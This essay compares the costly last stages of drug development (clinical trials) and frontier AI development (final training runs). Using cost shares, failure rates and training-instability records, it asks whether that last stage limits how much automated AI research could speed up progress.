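# Clinical trials and frontier training runs: does an expensive last stage limit automated AI research?

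## How drugs and frontier AI models are developed, and why their last stages are compared

A new medicine normally goes on sale only after clinical trials, which are experiments on human volunteers. The trials come at the end of a long process in which researchers first look for promising compounds in the laboratory and test them on animals. Each of these early tests is cheap compared with the trials. Most candidates that enter trials fail there.

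Companies that build large AI models also start with cheap tests and end with an expensive step. Their researchers try out ideas on small models, and then the company uses a great many computer chips for one long training run, which produces the model it releases. AI systems have begun to take over the early work and now run many experiments. If the final training run plays the same role in AI as clinical trials do in medicine, this help may speed up progress only a little, because the slow and expensive part would remain. Judging whether the comparison holds requires knowing what happens at each stage in both fields.

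### From a target to an approved drug

Work on a drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity contributes to a disease. In the cancer example that Jones (2025) gives in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, researchers identify a mutation that drives the cancer and work out the structure and function of the protein involved. They then look for a compound that disrupts the harmful process strongly enough and with few side effects. A common way to find one is screening, in which a laboratory tests a large collection of compounds against the target and chemists modify the few that show an effect.

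Researchers next test the best compounds in cell cultures and animals. At this stage they study the drug's chemical and physical characteristics, and whether it is safe and has the desired effect in a living organism, as Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* explains. All the work up to this point is called "preclinical". In the United States, a company then usually files an application with the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before giving the drug to people.

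A drug goes through three phases of human trials before approval. The phases generally run in sequence, though the US regulation, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, lets them overlap.

Phase I tests a drug's safety. Researchers give the drug to a small group, often of healthy people, to learn how it behaves in the body and which side effects appear as the dose rises. The University of North Carolina's *Summary of the Clinical Trial Phases* lists the group's size as 20 to 100 people.

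In Phase II, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred people who have the disease and get their first real indication of whether it works. That is too few patients to show that the drug is beneficial, as the FDA points out, so researchers mostly use the results to learn more about safety and to design the next phase.

Phase III is meant to be the decisive test of a drug. Researchers compare the drug with a placebo, existing treatments or both, and watch for side effects that smaller trials missed. These trials have 300 to 3,000 participants according to UNC, and up to 30,000 according to the Merck Manuals. Much of this variation comes from differences in the endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures. An osteoporosis drug, for example, has to reduce fractures, which are infrequent even among people at high risk. So Phase III trials for such drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000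 people, according to Teslo in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

If the results are good, the company submits them to the regulator, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale. Studies after approval, often called Phase IV, follow several thousand more people.

Once trials begin, the company can no longer change the molecule. It can still adjust the dose, the choice of patients and the structure of the trial, as the essay *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* explains. But even excluding one group of patients requires a formal amendment, new ethics approvals and new consent forms at every site. Nearly all the room for invention is therefore in the preclinical years. Teslo also distinguishes between small early trials, which are mainly for learning how a drug acts in the human body and can be repeated fairly quickly, and large Phase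 III trials, which are mainly for validation.

### From an idea to a released model

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model. The first and usually largest part of training is pretraining, in which the model goes through an enormous amount of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would give the correct tokens a higher probability.

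The measure of success is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3. Developers usually judge a model by its loss on held-out text, meaning text not used in training.

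Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train a model. A common rule of thumb for standard models is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes four times the compute.

A pretrained model continues text, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers address this by training the model further on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. "Final training run" here means all the training that produces a released model, including post-training. This is a simplification. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains that the group considered sorting research work by such stages but decided against it, partly because real training processes can be much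 more tangled.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how a new idea gets into a final run at the company. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, and integrate successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process.

Developers first test an idea at small scale. The idea might be a change to the network's structure, a new mix of training data or better hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson et al., 2025) tested some known improvements on a model with about 165 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model also discussed there, has 671 billion, roughly four thousand times as many.

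Developers use scaling laws to bridge a gap like that. They train several cheap models of different sizes, fit a formula to the losses and use it to estimate the loss of a costly model before training it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* adds that developers can compare such estimates for different pretraining choices, such as two datasets, before deciding which large model to train.

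Promising ideas then move up to mid-sized runs. Josephson describes experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are powerful AI chips from Nvidia. These runs are small for a leading laboratory but far beyond what most independent researchers can afford. The next step up is near-frontier experiments, which use a sizeable fraction of a laboratory's compute, say 1%.

In the final run, the developer combines many changes that researchers had often tested separately. Staff monitor the run and correct problems as they emerge. The finished model then goes through evaluations of its abilities and safety before the developer decides whether to release it.

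A Phase III trial usually tests one molecule that nobody may alter, while a final training run combines many ideas, and engineers can repair it along the way. US law divides drug trials into phases, but no regulation does the same for AI research. Companies follow the steps above by custom and can drop or merge them when they find a cheaper method.

### The argument in separate premises

People in both fields say that testing ideas is harder than having them. Mahajan, who works at a startup that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, says in *AI After Drug Development* that drug developers very rarely lack interesting ideas at the outset, but that testing each one is enormously expensive. *AIM* (2026), a paper on how automated AI researchers should manage their ideas, similarly argues that getting reliable evidence about an idea, by implementing and checking it, takes the most resources. But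 this applies to any resource-intensive test, so it isn't by itself a reason to single out the final training run.

The argument that automation will run into the last stage needs more than this imbalance. It has four premises:

1. The last stage takes most of the cost and time of development.
2. Candidates often fail there.
3. Early, cheap tests predict the result of the last stage poorly.
4. Research labour, whether human or automated, cannot replace what the last stage consumes. In medicine that is patients and years of observation, and in AI it is compute.

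If all four are true, automating the early stages should barely speed up progress, because the last stage would be the binding constraint, meaning the part that sets the pace of the whole process.

Simple algebra shows how each premise affects the conclusion. Suppose a developer works on one candidate at a time. Early work takes time *e*, the last stage takes time *l*, and the candidate then succeeds with probability *q*. The average time per success is (*e* + *l*)/*q*. If automation cuts *e* to zero, this falls to *l*/*q*, so progress speeds up by a factor of at most 1 + *e*/*l*. If the last stage takes four times as long as the early work (an invented figure), even instant early work would make progress only 1.25 times as fast. Real companies work on many candidates at once, but the same formula holds for money if *e* and *l* stand for costs.

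The first premise is that *e*/*l* is small. Even so, there are two ways to raise output. One is to choose better candidates. If half of them fail in the last stage, perfect selection beforehand would double the output of that stage without making it any faster. The third premise is that early tests cannot select so well. The other way is to shorten or shrink the last stage, and the fourth premise is that more research labour alone cannot do this.

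For AI, the formula omits how much better each success is than the last. A final run can include ten improvements as easily as one, provided they work together. Automated researchers who found good ideas faster could therefore put more into every run, and progress would speed up even if the runs stayed as slow and expensive as before. A sceptic would have to reply that small tests can't show which ideas will still work at full scale. The sceptic's argument then depends heavily on the third premise, more than it does in medicine, where each trial tests little more than one candidate.

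### Who has made the comparison

No single author seems to have made this whole argument. Its parts come from the literature on drug research productivity and from a separate debate about whether limited compute would hold back automated AI research.

Jones, an economist, comes closest to connecting them. His model has three main factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how well it performs them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. He illustrates the third with two equally important inputs that both start at 1. If bottlenecks are strong, so that the inputs combine as a harmonic mean, improving one input without limit raises total output only to 2. Amdahl's law, which describes how much a computer system speeds up when only some of its parts get faster, has the same form.

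He then applies the model to particular fields. Where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, a superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously. Where experiments are a large share of the work, as in drug development or particle physics, even superintelligence might speed things up only modestly. He therefore uses drugs and software as opposite examples. But building a frontier model resembles software design in its early stages and is rather more like particle physics at the end, when researchers have to wait for a very large machine.

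Teslo makes the drug half of the argument in reply to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. She objects that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the duration of its trial. A better molecule raises the chance of success, *q*, but leaves the duration, *l*, unchanged, because researchers must still recruit patients and wait for the outcome to appear. She also thinks that AI will need far more data from people, which come from trials, before it can design drugs that are nearly certain to work.

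The AI half of the comparison comes from the debate about a "software intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptics' case before disputing it: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works", and experiments take compute, however many automated researchers write the code. Josephson argues that, historically, the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Direct evidence is scarce because testing how well an innovation works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, as Ho and Whitfill note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and few organisations have that much.

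Forethought disputes the third premise, replying that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a laboratory's compute. Forethought's companion report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, disputes the fourth, arguing that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the last stage might keep getting faster. Drug companies can't speed up their last stage in quite the same way. Better methods can't make a bone fracture sooner, although a company can sometimes get permission to measure something that shows up earlier.

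Most of this debate concerns compute for experiments, and the final run comes up mainly as something to predict from them. This matters for the comparison because, if final runs seldom fail, they are closer to production than to testing, and the closest match to a Phase III trial may be the large test runs just before the final one.

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, compares the two industries step by step and matches training runs with the manufacture of the drug substance. It finds no equivalent in AI for clinical trials, since developers release their models without a controlled trial in the real world. The essay is about safety and favors AI companies adopting something like Phase III. But this comparison also implies that AI developers have so far skipped the stage that slows drug companies down the most.

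## How much of the cost and time falls in the last stage

The usual figures for drugs appear in *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US Department of Health and Human Services. It estimates that the clinical phase takes around 95 months on average and the work before it takes 31 months. It attributes 69% of research and development (R&D) costs to the clinical phase. These figures seem to support the premise that the last stage takes most of the cost and time.

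*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) surveyed ten companies about 106 drugs that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007. The companies knew what they had spent on each drug's trials, but they couldn't assign all of their laboratory spending to particular drugs. The paper therefore compared their total laboratory spending with their total trial spending five years later, because that is roughly the time from the middle of the laboratory period to the middle of the trial period. Laboratory work accounted for 30.8% of the total and trials for the other 69%. Per approved drug, this is $430 million and $965 million in 2013 dollars, including money spent on drugs that failed.

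### What the drug figures leave out

The 31 months run from the synthesis of the compound to its first test in a person. DiMasi and colleagues left out the time spent on discovery before synthesis, because it varies a lot and has no clear starting point, but they counted the cost of discovery. The original study contradicts Sertkaya and Berger's description of the 31 months as including the search for a target.

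The missing time can be very long if it includes the basic science. *Timelines of translational science* reports a median of 29 years from the start of research on a drug's underlying technology to the first clinical trials, and then 8 years to approval. Much of that research takes place outside drug companies, so it hardly appears in their accounts. If AI can speed up this research, the 31-month figure understates how much time automation could save.

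The 95 months also cover more than the decisive test. On average, 20 months pass between the start of Phase I and the start of Phase II, 30 more until Phase III starts, and 31 more until the company applies for approval. The regulator's review takes another 16. Phase III takes up just under a quarter of the time from synthesis to approval, less than the two earlier phases combined. Testing a drug in Phase III costs $255 million on average, ten times as much as in Phase I, but far fewer drugs get that far, so Phase III accounts for about a third of all R&D spending.

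Most other estimates put the trials' share of the total cost below 69%. Paul and colleagues put it at 63% in 2010, according to *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) found a range of 50 to 58% in the few studies that break down the total. One reason the estimates differ is the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up. Companies spend the laboratory money first and wait longest to get it back, so including the cost of capital raises the laboratory share. When DiMasi and colleagues include it, trials fall to 57% of the total.

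Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, used databases of actual contracts to price trials and found much lower costs. Their figures imply that trials cost about $312 million per approved drug, including failures. But they set laboratory costs at 44.6% of trial costs, the ratio from DiMasi's study, so their split between the two doesn't independently confirm his. If trials cost $312 million and laboratory work cost DiMasi's $430 million, trials would be only a little over 40% of the total. The two studies cover different mixes of companies, so this isn't a serious estimate, but it shows how much the 69% depends on one set of confidential company figures.

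Newer data don't show that trials have become faster. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them, reports a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025 in *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). An article by one of its executives in Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so that improvement was lost by 2025.

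### Why trials take so long

A trial's length depends mainly on recruitment and on follow-up, the wait for outcomes to appear. Recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to the same executive.

The time needed for follow-up depends on the disease. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) point out in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that trials of treatments for late-stage cancer are shorter than trials for early-stage cancer or prevention. If the outcome being measured is death, researchers have to wait for some of the patients to die, and patients with early cancers usually live longer. A company can enrol more patients so that enough deaths occur sooner, but then it has to find and pay for them.

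A trial can also finish sooner by measuring something that happens before death, such as the disease getting worse. In one study of metastatic breast cancer, the median time until the disease got worse was 7.1 months, compared with 21.6 months until death, according to *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making*. The saving is limited, however. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* cites an analysis that found a median saving of about 11 months, and reports that these early measures mostly predict survival poorly.

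Companies spend some of the ten years between trials, deciding whether to continue and preparing the next trial. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) found that these gaps typically add 17 months, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by another 3 months in 2025. This time doesn't depend on biology, so better software could plausibly shorten it.

### What AI companies spend on final runs

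AI companies seem to divide their money very differently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of released models:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
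| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu took these totals and worked out separately what the companies' released models had cost to train. They allowed for a delay of one quarter between the spending and the release. To get the cost of a run, they started with the number of arithmetic operations it took and converted that into dollars:

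cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that real training achieves. Denain and Wu assumed mostly 15 to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips that can do 989 trillion operations per second needs about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation, and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu repeated their calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from the assumed ranges to see how uncertain the shares were.

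These estimates are quite uncertain. A single MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. If anything, 12% is too low, because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

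The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of OpenAI's accounts. The reports listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion as that year's share of research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total.

All three figures are shares of spending. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs, while engineers keep them busy in a final run. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

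### The length and cost of a final run

Epoch estimated that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $370 million. Using the low end of every range gives $130 million, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion.

A trial has to last long enough for patients' outcomes to appear, but nothing similar sets the length of a training run. By the formula above, twice as many chips could finish the same run in half the time for the same money, if utilisation didn't fall. In practice, a company may not have the extra chips or may not be able to connect them well enough.

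Final runs don't always grow from one model to the next. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the share for final runs may well have fallen. That share could have changed again since then. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

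### Comparing like with like

The gap between 69% for drugs and 10% for OpenAI may overstate how much less the last stage matters in AI, because the two studies count failures differently. DiMasi and colleagues include the trials of failed drugs in clinical spending. Denain and Wu count only released models as final runs, so if a company trains a huge model and then drops it, they count that run as an experiment.

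If drug costs are counted the way AI costs are, taking one average drug through all three phases costs $339 million, or 24% of the $1,395 million that companies spend per approved drug. Phase III alone is 18%. These shares are close to those of the AI companies, so most of the apparent difference comes from how the costs are counted. Drug companies spend the rest of the trial money on drugs that fail.

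Counting AI costs the way drug costs are counted would require knowing how much companies spend on large runs they never release, which they rarely publish. But the OpenAI estimate allows a rough check. If OpenAI had trained and abandoned one more model as expensive as GPT-4.5 in 2024, the last stage would have accounted for 17% of its R&D compute spending. Reaching 69% would have required about eight such models in one year, which seems very unlikely given how many chips each one ties up for months.

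The start of the last stage is unclear in other ways too. Experimental compute, which here means all R&D compute except final runs, includes the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run. It also includes generating synthetic data, some of which goes straight into the final model and could equally count as part of producing it. A broader definition of the last stage would therefore raise AI's share above 10 or 20%, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

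### What instant early work would gain

Amdahl's law turns shares of time into limits on progress:

speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that improves, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. As *s* grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*), the same maximum as 1 + *e*/*l* in the previous section.

For drugs, the part before trials takes 31 of 126 months, so *p* is about 0.25. Making this part ten times as fast would speed up the whole by a factor of 1.28. Making it instantaneous would raise this only to 1.33, so a drug that used to take ten and a half years would take just under eight. Halving the length of the clinical phase would speed up the whole more, by a factor of 1.6.

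The limit on the speedup depends on what one counts, but it stays below twofold in both of these cases. If the discovery work before synthesis took another three years (an assumption) and AI made that instantaneous too, the limit would rise to 1.7. If AI instead removed the 31 months and the 17 months of gaps between trials, it would be 1.6. Free laboratory work would let companies develop 44% more drugs on the same budget, assuming that the new candidates succeeded as often as the old ones.

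Epoch's range for the length of GPT-4.5's final training run is 90 to 165 days. Suppose a company trains one new large model a year and doesn't begin work on the next until the previous model's final run is over. If everything except the final run became instantaneous, the company could produce models 4.1 times as fast with 90-day runs and 2.2 times as fast with 165-day runs.

With a new model every six months, the same calculation gives only 1.1 to 2.0. At the lower end, this is a tighter limit than for drugs. But a company doesn't need a long pretraining run for every release. OpenAI built its o-series reasoning models on top of earlier models, and Epoch assumed that this took 1 to 30% of the base model's compute. Companies can also prepare the next model while the current one is still training. The final run therefore limits how often models improve less than its length suggests.

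### The cost of experiments

The AI calculation above assumes that experiments take no time to run, which overstates the speedup. Suppose the final run takes 120 days of a year, and researchers spend half of the remaining 245 days waiting for results. If AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the year's work would still take about 242 days, a speedup of 1.5.

The companies' budgets show something similar. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff, according to Epoch AI. If AI had done all its employees' work for free, the total would have fallen by 28%, and the same money would have paid for 1.4 times as much research. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except running its models for customers, so the same calculation gives 1.7 times as much. Both factors are too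 high, since not all staff do research and automated researchers need compute of their own.

These factors are about as low as those for drugs. But in AI the remaining cost is mostly experimental compute, and an experiment takes the same amount of compute whoever designs it. One reason companies spend so much on it, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), is that they need to test whether algorithms work at larger scales. So the binding constraint may be between the first idea and the final run.

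OpenAI's budget for 2024 supports this view. The same chips can be used for experiments or a final training run, so the company could have made its final runs several times larger by running fewer experiments. It presumably thought the experiments were worth more. A drug company doesn't have this choice, because it can't use trial patients to screen compounds.

For the same reason, savings on experiments would be very valuable. If OpenAI had been able to learn the same things with half the experimental compute, it could have spent nearly six times as much on final runs within the same budget. Halving the cost of the final runs would have freed only about 5% of that budget. Automated researchers could save on experiments by choosing better ones or running smaller ones, but how much they could save depends on how well small runs predict large ones.

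Companies that follow the leaders offer a partial test of how much experimentation is necessary. They can learn from others which ideas work, so they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, since its share for final runs is the highest of the three companies and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai is also well behind the frontier, but its share is about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion from.

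## How often the last stage fails, and what a failure costs

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Citeline, a company that sells data on drug development, tracked how many development programmes passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives success rates of 47.3% for Phase I, 28.0% for Phase II, 55.0% for Phase III and 91.8% for the regulator's review. The likelihood of approval, meaning the chance that a programme entering Phase I ends in an approved drug, is the product of these four rates:

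0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067

At an approval rate of 6.7%, companies have to start about 15 programmes for every approval. If 40% of programmes passed Phase II instead of 28%, the approval rate would rise to 9.6%, and companies would have to start about 10.5.

However, the number of Phase III programmes per approval would stay at about 2, because it depends only on the last two rates (1/(0.550 × 0.918)). This matters because Phase III is so expensive. The table below combines Citeline's rates with the average trial costs from DiMasi and colleagues' study, roughly $25 million for Phase I, $59 million for Phase II and $255 million for Phase III.

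| Stage | Programmes entering, per approval | Programmes failing, per approval | Trial costs of each failure | Total cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 15.0 | 7.9 | $25 million | $200 million |
| Phase II | 7.1 | 5.1 | $84 million | $430 million |
| Phase III | 2.0 | 0.9 | $339 million | $300 million |
| Review | 1.1 | 0.1 | $339 million | $30 million |

By this estimate, companies spend about $1.3 billion on trials per approval, and nearly three quarters of that goes to programmes that fail. Raising the Phase II success rate to 40% would cut this spending by 18%. The same proportional improvement in Phase III, from 55% to 79%, would cut it by 30%, because companies would also need fewer Phase III trials. These figures are rough because DiMasi counted drugs, while Citeline counts a drug separately for each disease it might treat, and later programmes for the same drug probably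 cost less.

Success rates have been falling. Earlier versions of the analysis put the likelihood of approval at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. The largest change is in Phase I, where the success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor explains that companies now often include patients in Phase I and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can abandon weak drugs before paying for larger trials. However, success rates also fell in Phases II and III, where abandoning weak drugs early should have raised them. Part of the decline comes from the growing share of cancer drugs, which have only a 4.7% likelihood of approval. Another part comes from competition, as Chancellor argues in pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*, because many companies pursue similar drugs and only those that stand out have much chance of making money.

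Drugs entering clinical trials failed about as often in the 1960s as in the 2010s. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 estimates from 25 publications and found an average failure rate of 89.7% in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s. Laboratory methods improved greatly over that time, though companies may also have moved on to harder diseases.

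### Why estimates of drug success differ

Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found a likelihood of approval about twice Citeline's. They counted the active ingredients that 18 large companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022, and the new drugs the FDA approved for those companies in that period. The likelihood of approval averaged 14.3% across companies and ranged from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Pooling the companies gives 274 approvals for 2,092 ingredients, which is 13.1%, or one in 7.6.

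Much of the gap probably comes from what the two studies count. If a company tests a drug against four diseases and wins approval for one, Citeline would record one success in four attempts, while Schuhmacher and colleagues would record one success in one attempt.

The two studies also cover different companies. Citeline's data include many small biotech firms, whose drugs fail more often. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Carpenter, Lauffenburger and Franklin, 2016) followed 640 drugs that entered Phase III or similarly decisive trials between 1998 and 2008. The FDA approved 42% of the drugs from large companies and 28% of those from smaller ones. Large companies also buy many of their drugs from small firms. If they buy after the early trials, they get drugs that passed those trials, and the drugs that failed are counted as the small firms' failures.

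Timing causes further differences. BIO's *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016), an earlier analysis of the same database, explains the phase-by-phase method, which divides the number of programmes that advanced from each phase by the number that either advanced or stopped. Programmes still in progress don't count. The 6.7% comes from multiplying phase rates calculated this way, so it doesn't describe any actual group of drugs, since most of those in Phase III during the period had entered Phase I years before. Schuhmacher and colleagues avoid multiplying rates from different groups, but they count drugs still in trials at the end of 2022 as lacking approval, which lowers their result.

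Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. The count of ingredients is closer to how many new molecules companies must test in people to get one new medicine, and the count of programmes is closer to how often a plan to treat a particular disease succeeds. Some companies do much better than either average. Filipova and colleagues cite a study of 102 drug candidates at AstraZeneca between 2012 and 2016, of which 78.3% failed, so more than one in five succeeded.

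### Why drugs fail

Of the 640 drugs that Carpenter and colleagues followed, 344 failed. Of these, 57% failed because they didn't work well enough, 17% because of safety problems and 22% for commercial reasons. The researchers couldn't find a reason for the remaining 5%. Filipova and colleagues found a similar split over a longer period and across all phases: on average, companies attributed about 77% of failures to biological causes such as poor efficacy and toxicity, and 23.5% to commercial and other causes. Filipova's group, several of whom belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, present the 77% as evidence that animal tests predict poorly. In *Six decades of evidence*, a reply to a critic, they accept that the figure covers only the reasons companies reported and doesn't measure how much animal tests contributed to the failures.

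Some newer data seem to contradict this. A press release from the software company Epistemic AI (2026) describes an analysis of 3,180 Phase II and III trials that companies ended early between 2013 and 2023. The rate of such terminations rose from 11% to 22%, and business decisions overtook poor efficacy as the most common reason. AdisInsight's *Discontinued and Suspended clinical trials in 2024* lists 226 trials that stopped for strategic reasons between January and July 2024, and only 65 that stopped for efficacy or safety reasons.

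However, these counts cover only trials that stopped early. A company often learns that a drug doesn't work only when it analyses the results of a completed trial, and those failures are not included in the counts. A merger or a change of strategy can end a trial at any time. So the counts make business reasons look more important than they are for drugs as a whole, although the rise over the decade may still be real.

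Commercial and scientific reasons are also hard to separate. The review *Drug repurposing* describes Thymitaq, a cancer drug that was "clearly active" but not enough better than existing treatments to justify the investment. Companies may have reasons to call a failure commercial. Carpenter and colleagues found published trial results for only 6 of the 74 drugs that failed for commercial reasons, so outsiders can rarely check.

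The causes of failure limit what better early research could achieve. If perfect predictions had kept every drug that would fail on efficacy or safety out of these late trials, 386 of the 640 drugs would have entered, and 296 of those, or 77%, would have won approval somewhere in the world. The actual approval rate was 46%. Companies would have avoided 254 expensive failures, but nearly a quarter of the drugs that entered would still have failed for business or unknown reasons.

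### Breakdowns and unstable training runs

An AI training run can fail because machines break down or the training becomes unstable. It can also finish normally but produce a model that is worse than the developer hoped, or that the developer considers too dangerous to release. Developers publish a lot about breakdowns and instability but very little about disappointing or dangerous models.

Interruptions are frequent in large training runs. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and hardware problems caused roughly 78% of the unexpected ones. Staff had to make a significant manual repair only three times. Useful training took up more than 90% of the 54 days, so each interruption took away less than 17 minutes on average.

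The interruptions set training back so little because of checkpoints, which are saved copies of its whole state. A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the random number seeds and the state of the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters (*MoFa*, 2025). After a fault, engineers or their software replace the broken part and continue from the latest checkpoint, so the run loses only the work done since then.

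Larger runs break down more often because they have more parts. According to *TrainMover* (2024), the average time between failures was 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 run, which used 16 times as many chips but failed only about three times as often. Recovery can also be very efficient at this scale. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that ByteDance kept training productive 97% of the time over three months on 9,600 chips.

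Reinforcement learning adds things that can break, since the model has to attempt tasks and other programs have to score the results. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a run that engineers had to restart because the grading program had become unreachable over the network. As in pretraining, the remedy is to save checkpoints. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large reinforcement-learning run in which the developers saved one every two steps, so a failure of the training machines could erase at most two steps of work.

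Training can also become unstable, meaning that the model suddenly gets worse even though the machines are working properly. The usual sign is a sharp jump in the loss, called a loss spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Chinese model family Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower a model's test scores nearly to the level of random guessing. Ling's developers didn't manage to eliminate spikes. When one occurred, they skipped that parameter update and mixed the data back in later.

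Some large runs have almost no such trouble. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in about two months, and reports in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had no irrecoverable loss spikes and never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint because of a spike. Meta also saw few spikes with Llama 3.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a more difficult run. A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six models and published their full training logs. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had spikes throughout its pretraining. The team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back, but in 40 cases it had to return to an older one. The longest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, just under 1% of the run's 450,000.

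In the worst stretch, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team restarted from step 199,500, but the loss usually spiked again at nearly the same place. The run got past it only after the team went back to step 196,000. New spikes then appeared a little further on, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before going back to step 200,000 solved the problem. The team deliberately lets its software keep retrying, because an engineer can infer from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint itself may be bad.

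Size alone doesn't explain which runs are unstable. The team's 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks, while its 32-billion-parameter model needed 13 over about the same number of steps.

These cases all come from developers who finished a model and chose to write about it. A company that could not stabilize its run would have little reason to publish a report, so the public record probably makes large runs look more reliable than they are.

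### Disappointing and dangerous models

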